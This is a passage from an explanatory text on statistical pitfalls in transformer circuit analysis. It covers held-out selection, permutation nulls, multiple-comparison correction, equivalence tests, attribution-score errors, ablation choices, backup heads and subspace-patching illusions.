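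Choosing prompts by their results is circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, notice that some became more active and others less, and then split the neurons by their initial activity. The equivalent for the invented head would be splitting the prompts by whether the ablation lowered or raised the logit difference. If the effects followed a bell curve around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.35, the two groups would average about 0.31 and −0.25. Both averages could look highly significant on 20 prompts, even if the head did the same thing on both kinds of sentence. Splitting by name order avoids this because the analyst can assign each prompt to a group without seeing its effect.

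### Selecting on some prompts and measuring on others

The standard remedy is to select heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Sampling errors in the new set are independent of the selection, so the new averages are unbiased. If the analyst shortlists ten heads, the second stage only has to correct for ten tests. The Bonferroni threshold becomes 0.005, and 199 random controls are enough instead of 2,879.

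Every step that influences the choice has to use only the selection set. Kriegeskorte and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that used brain activity to predict which of two tasks a person was doing. They trained it on half the scans and tested it on the other half, but had used all the scans to choose the voxels. It appeared to be more than 90 percent accurate, and the same procedure gave similar accuracy on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test scans, accuracy fell to chance. In circuit analysis, a final ablation on held-out prompts is similarly compromised if the analyst used those prompts to compute the attribution scores that determined the shortlist.

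The two sets also have to be independent. Prompts that put new names in the same ten templates would share any quirks of those templates, so the analyst should hold out whole templates. The held-out set provides an independent check only once, because changing the shortlist after seeing the results makes that set part of the selection.

If prompts are scarce, the analyst can use *cross-validation*, holding out a small part of the data, selecting heads on the rest, and repeating this with a different part held out each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone from scratch in every round. The selected heads may therefore differ between rounds, so the combined result is mainly evidence about the selection procedure rather than about any single head.

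When several candidates tie, testing the chosen one on fresh prompts doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. On the bracket task, Jiang found that probes reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so no single layer was best. In a four-layer Mamba model, the choice fell on one layer in some training runs and on the next layer in others. Ablating the probe direction removed 12 to 14 percent of the accuracy above chance at one of these layers and none at the other. Jiang therefore fixed a rule for ties, which takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the highest accuracy.

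Even a large selection set may not separate the weak heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive a bound on the error of all the heads' average scores at once. It holds with probability 1 − δ for n independent pairs of prompts:

largest error ≤ ν × √(2 × ln(2 × number of heads / δ) / n),

where ν limits how widely the scores spread, much like a standard deviation. The same mathematics applies to average ablation effects. With 144 heads, ν = 0.35, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, every average is within about 0.033 of its true value. The shortlist is then certain to contain the right heads only if the last head on it and the first one left off truly differ by more than 0.065. Weak heads usually lie closer together than that, so luck may decide which of them make the list.

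### Repeating the whole search under exchanged labels

An analyst can build the search into the null distribution instead of holding out prompts. In the simplest version, the analyst makes 999 null heat maps by randomly reversing the signs of all heads' effects on each prompt, as for a line-up, and records the largest average effect in each map. A head passes if its average effect exceeds this maximum in at least 95 percent of the maps. With 20 prompts, the cutoff for the invented example would be about 0.28 if the heads were independent. This cutoff accounts for all 144 heads, so the limit on rank p-values is no longer a problem.

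Li and colleagues extend the idea to a search with several stages. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, sequences of 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 A's. The model then had to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The *count effect* is the change in the logit difference between these words when the number of B's rises from 50 to 150.

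The search ranks all the heads by an attribution score and keeps 192. It then tests these one at a time, keeps 48, and builds a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding the most useful head. Ablating a good set should remove the count effect, and replacing the set's outputs with their averages from the opposite count should reproduce it. The test score is the average improvement on these two goals, in logits, and can't exceed the count effect.

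The *selection-matched null* works as follows:

1. Match each low-count prompt with a high-count prompt in which the B's and C's follow the same random ordering.
2. Swap the labels "low" and "high" within each pair with probability 1/2, separately for the prompts used for selection, evaluation and replacement averages.
3. Run the entire search again on the relabelled selection prompts.
4. Score the resulting set of heads on the relabelled evaluation prompts.
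5. Repeat this 99 times and compute a p-value with the rank formula.

The design used 48 pairs for selection, 96 for evaluation and 48 for the replacement averages. The real search scored 2.69, with a 95 percent interval of 2.55 to 2.80 that treats the chosen heads as fixed. None of the 99 relabelled searches scored that high, which gives p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 searches. The true probability of a relabelled search scoring that high could still be up to 3.7 percent. Li and colleagues also studied three fixed orderings of the symbols but couldn't test them, because each gives only one distinct pair of prompts, however many times the model runs it.

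The test is easier to pass than it looks, because swapping labels at random nearly cancels the count effect. In a separate experiment at lower numerical precision, the count effect was about 3.2. With 96 pairs and random signs, it would typically shrink to about 3.2/√96, or 0.33, and the score can't exceed this reduced effect. A set of heads that scored only 1 on the real labels would probably also have beaten all 99 trials. The result is good evidence that the count affects the output and that the selected heads carry some of this effect, but weak evidence that the search chose the best heads.

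Comparing the selected heads with random sets from the same layers is more informative on that point. In the lower-precision experiment, the selected sets removed 87 percent of the count effect on average, and the random sets removed 7 percent. Li and colleagues also tested heads on a task that was not used to select them. The model read 16 short reports, for instance about whether an item was open or closed, and answered yes or no to whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets and 15.2 for heads chosen on reports of this kind. The shared heads may process the evidence or only help produce the yes/no answer.

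Li and colleagues say that rejecting their null hypothesis doesn't show that the mechanism is unique, that the set is as small as possible, or that the model's answer to the symbols is correct in any meaningful sense. Three of their searches, each using a different random ordering, found different sets, with a Jaccard index as low as 5/9.

### What strict correction costs

The main objection to strict correction is that it discards real effects along with false ones. With 200 prompts, a head with a true effect of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.35 has about a 90 percent chance of passing an uncorrected test, but only about a 34 percent chance with Bonferroni. If a model had 20 such heads, the analyst would find about 18 without the correction and about 7 with it. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, every method they compared missed more real effects as the number of tests grew.

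This loss matters most when the analyst can't get more data, as with the multiple-choice benchmark task that has only 110 training prompts. It also matters in exploratory work and when many weak heads add up to a large effect. In these cases the analyst can choose the shortlist by controlling the false discovery rate, or without any correction, and save the strict test for fresh prompts.

The loss is easier to avoid in tasks like naming, where a generator can supply more prompts. The table shows how many independent prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the same head after a Bonferroni correction, and how many controls a rank test would need to reach the same threshold.

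| Candidates tested | Prompts for a test against zero | Minimum controls for a rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head named in advance | about 150 | 19 |
| 144 heads | about 375 | 2,879 |
| 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small | about 610 | 649,819 |

To show that an effect isn't zero, searching 144 heads takes only two and a half times as many prompts as testing one, and searching every edge takes about four times as many. Correction takes much more computation when the claim is that a component's effect is larger than those of irrelevant components, because the number of controls grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

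Correcting for multiple tests can also favour weak effects. Shi and colleagues apply Bonferroni when they test every edge of a circuit, with the null hypothesis that the edge is necessary. In a single test against 1,000 random edges, an edge is called unnecessary unless its effect is larger than those of about 88 percent of them. In a circuit of 100 edges, the correction lowers that cutoff to about 87 percent, so slightly more weak edges stay in the circuit. The test counts the random edges with smaller effects and compares that count with 90 percent of the total. Its p-values can therefore be far smaller than 1/1,001, so 1,000 random edges are enough even after the correction.

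## What a statistical test cannot settle

Correcting for a search reduces false positives, but if hardly any effect is exactly zero, a test with enough prompts will still detect even tiny ones. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance over 100,000 sentences. With that many, a head with the invented head's spread of 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.0011, so a drop of 0.0022, less than a tenth of a percent of the logit difference, would be significant at 0.05. Nearly all 144 heads might pass, and a significant result would reflect the number of prompts more than anything about the head.

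This is a good objection to testing against zero with a very large sample. It has less force with 20 or 200 prompts, where even the direction of a weak effect is uncertain. It also doesn't apply to tests whose null hypothesis is a value other than zero.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Before running the ablation, the analyst can state the smallest effect that would matter. For the naming task this might be 0.15, or 5 percent of the normal logit difference of 3.0. The analyst then reports an interval and compares it with zero and 0.15. In the table, the first two intervals belong to the invented head, and the other three belong to heads that might turn up in the same search.

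| 95 percent interval | Is the effect different from zero? | Is it smaller than 0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 to 0.24 (20 prompts) | Undecided | Undecided |
| 0.065 to 0.095 (2,000 independent prompts) | Yes | Yes |
| −0.01 to 0.02 | Undecided | Yes |
| 0.10 to 0.22 | Yes | Undecided |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | Yes | No |

With 2,000 independent prompts, the invented head's effect is real and, by this standard, too small to matter. With 20 prompts, the effect isn't statistically significant, but the analyst can't call it negligible either.

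The formal version of the second comparison is an *equivalence test*. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least 0.15 in either direction. The analyst runs one test against 0.15 and another against −0.15, and calls the effect negligible only if both reject at the 0.05 level. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies between the two limits, since each test leaves 5 percent on one side. On 2,000 prompts, the limit of 0.15 is about nine standard errors above the invented head's average, so the test easily rejects the null hypothesis.

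An equivalence test doesn't always need so much data. If the true effect is 0.08, about 155 independent prompts give an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 0.15, and showing that it isn't zero takes roughly as many. If the true effect is 0.14, the same chance of showing that it is below 0.15 requires about 7,600 prompts.

The answer depends on the limit. The interval from 20 prompts lies below a limit of 0.3 but not 0.15, so an analyst who chose the limit after seeing the interval could get either answer. The analyst therefore has to choose the limit beforehand, as Kousar and Zia did with their margin.

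Individually negligible effects can add up, so an analyst who wants to leave many weak heads out of a circuit should ablate them together and compare the combined drop with the limit for the whole circuit. The test also measures only the average effect, so a head with strong but opposite effects on two kinds of prompt could pass as negligible.

### Attribution scores that miss strong effects

More prompts narrow an interval, but they don't correct a measurement that is wrong on every prompt. Attribution scores can be wrong this way because they replace the ablation with a straight-line estimate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared such scores with real patching effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and identified two reasons why a strong component can get a weak score.

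Saturation can make the straight-line estimate of an ablation's effect far too small. An attention head turns a score for each word into weights that sum to 1. Once one word has almost all the weight, a small change in its score barely changes the weight, so the slope is nearly zero. Suppose a word's score, relative to the others, is 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and the replacement would lower the score to −2 and the weight to 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small. If the head is saturated on every prompt, averaging over more prompts won't correct the error. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight line only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

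An estimate can also go wrong through *cancellation*. A component can raise the right answer directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11 percent makes it −1.00 and the estimated total zero. To make cancellation less likely to hide an effect, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Among the neurons whose scores this corrected in one experiment, two of the three worst misses had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

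The method with both changes is called AtP\*. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the second change helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. In this case, more data does remove part of the error.

The natural check on an attribution score is direct ablation. Kramár and colleagues patch the highest-ranked components one by one, which exposes any that scored too high. It can't expose those that scored too low, because nobody patches them. For these they propose a statistical bound:

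1. Set aside the components with the highest scores, for example the top 1,024.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest and a prompt pair, patch the whole subset at once, and record the change in the output. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, take the average change for subsets that include it and subtract the average for subsets that don't.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ, and note the largest p-value among all the components.
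5. Find the smallest θ for which this p-value is still below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

The analyst can be 99 percent confident that anything the scores missed has an effect no larger than this θ. Suppose the difference in step 3 is 0.02 for the least certain component, with a standard error of 0.015. The analyst can then rule out an effect of 0.06, which is 2.7 standard errors above that difference (p ≈ 0.004), but not an effect of 0.04, which is only 1.3 standard errors above it (p ≈ 0.09).

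The null hypothesis has the same form as in an equivalence test. The analyst doesn't need a Bonferroni correction because the claim is that *every* remaining component is weak. The claim fails if a single test fails, so adding components makes it harder to support by chance. The bound assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. It also covers only average effects, and Kramár and colleagues found a few components that mattered for just one particular name or object.

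Li and Subramani's comparison suggests that attribution errors can be large. They scored the same components on the same prompts with EAP-IG and with *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. They used 1,000 prompts per task, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

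### Results that depend on the replacement

Direct ablation avoids the straight-line error, but its result depends on what the analyst inserts. The naming circuit's reported faithfulness of 87 percent came from mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues inserted activations from single sentences instead, faithfulness was lower, and the difference had a p-value of 0.00001 when they ablated whole components. The test gave strong evidence that the two methods produce different results, but it couldn't show which result to trust. Ablating edges instead of components raised faithfulness substantially. When they ablated edges at the specified word positions, which most closely matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, the median was well over 100 percent.

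Miller and colleagues found that ablation methods can give different answers about whether an edge is necessary, even in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and their three search methods seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit as the correct answer and applied all three methods to edges, each method recovered it perfectly. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts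 as part of the task, which data cannot decide.

Li and Janson try to settle the choice of replacement value with *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step. Any other replacement that ignores the prompt is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do less damage on average than the best constant in it. If another such replacement does more damage, the excess can't come from losing the component's information about the prompt, because the best constant removes all of that information too. Li and Janson therefore attribute the excess to spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value itself.

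For the median component on the naming task in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of the damage the usual methods find for a typical component is spoofing, or harm from the replacement. Li and Janson measured damage as the loss relative to the full model's predictions, so the percentages don't carry over to the invented head's drop in logit difference. But they give serious reason to suspect that a weak effect might be largely spoofing. The analyst has to fit the constant on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another, or the damage will look too small.

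The practical check is to repeat the ablation with several replacements. For the invented head, the drops under mean and resample ablation (0.08 and 0.07) are below the limit of 0.15, but the drop under zero ablation (0.30) is twice that limit, as expected of a head that mainly supplies a constant. Li and Subramani's conclusions about whole circuits held when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. This is encouraging for broad comparisons between circuits, but it doesn't show that the size of a single weak effect would be equally stable.

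Agreement between replacements isn't conclusive, because they can share a fault. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

### Backup components

A component may contribute a lot and still have a weak ablation effect because other parts of the model make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. It measured each layer's total effect and direct effect. The *total effect* is the ordinary ablation effect, the change in the top answer's logit when the layer's output is replaced and the later layers run on the result. The *direct effect* is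 what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with all later layers held fixed.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

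If the model compensated for 70 percent of the invented head's direct contribution, the measured effect of 0.08 would imply a contribution of about 0.27. That is well above the limit of 0.15, even though the head easily passed the equivalence test. The 70 percent figure comes from whole layers in a much larger model, so it only shows what is possible. But Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads for the naming task in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The larger model compensated even though its training did not use dropout.

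*The Hydra Effect* uses two toy models to show how a component with a direct effect can have no total effect. In both, the output is the component's contribution plus that of a later part. In the backup model, the component contributes 1 and the later part 0, but if the component is removed, the later part contributes 1 instead. In the erasure model, the later part subtracts whatever the component added, so the output is 0 with or without the component.

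Distinguishing these cases requires *joint ablation*, because ablating the component alone gives the same result in both. Removing both parts lowers the backup model's output from 1 to 0, while the erasure model's output stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, suppose ablating the invented head causes a drop of 0.08 and ablating a second head causes a drop of 0.05, but ablating both causes a drop of 0.60 instead of the 0.13 expected from adding the two effects. Each head was then probably compensating for the loss of the other, and neither is negligible.

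It is hard to know which heads to ablate together, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and a backup may involve more than one head. The analyst can narrow the search by ablating the candidate and looking for later heads whose direct effect grows. The analyst should then run the joint ablation on fresh prompts, with random pairs of heads as controls, because the heads were again selected from many possibilities.

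Direct effects can't replace ablation effects as the measure of importance. A head that only passes information to later heads has no direct effect on the answer, however much the circuit depends on it. In many newer models, the next layer may also partly reverse a large direct effect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, even with nothing ablated, but did not find this pattern in GPT-2. Each layer adjusts the strength of its correction to what the previous layer wrote, so ablating a layer may remove both its contribution and the correction that would have followed.

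### Directions that only look important

The opposite error occurs when an irrelevant part of a network appears to have a strong effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when an analyst patches a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 when Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 when John's does, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the model's answer, but it is always 0. The component therefore does nothing for the task. Now the analyst patches the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together, from a Mary-first sentence into a John-first one:

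activation before patching = (−1, 0)

change along the diagonal = (1, 1)

activation after patching = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value it never takes in normal use, and the answer changes. The direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between the sentences but doesn't affect the answer, with a *dormant* part, which can affect the answer but normally never varies. The effect would be the same on every pair of sentences, so it would easily pass a significance test.

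Makelov and colleagues found such a case on the naming task using *distributed alignment search*, which learns the direction that, when patched, best produces the desired answer. The search found a direction in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers that seemed to encode the position of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that similar directions probably exist in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a circuit.

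In the toy example, patching the whole component exposes the problem, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of a part with the effect of the whole as a general check. It proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. In the example, patching the diagonal changes the second number by 1 and patching the direction perpendicular to it changes that number by −1, for a total of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the component has an opposite effect.

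One study found that learned directions often have a larger effect on a model's answer than replacing the whole state. In a small model judging film reviews, a direction learned with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire final state. Changing only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of the whole state, brought the learned effect close to that target across fourteen models. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective rather than from the network.

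Researchers disagree about what such an excess means. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is over whether two directions that normally cancel are both part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues accept that their example can be described this way, but think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Patching gives the same result on either view, so repeating it can't settle the dispute. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) traces the difficulty to the lack of ground truth about which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

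The analyst therefore needs independent evidence of the mechanism. For a direction inside an MLP layer, the weights provide some of it. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and maps them to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. The analyst can remove the disconnected part of the learned direction and patch what is left. If the effect disappears, it depended on variation in the disconnected part. The analyst can also check whether earlier heads write to the direction and later ones read from it. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream for the position of the names, and it held up in experiments on its role in the computation. They consider the illusion less likely in the residual stream.
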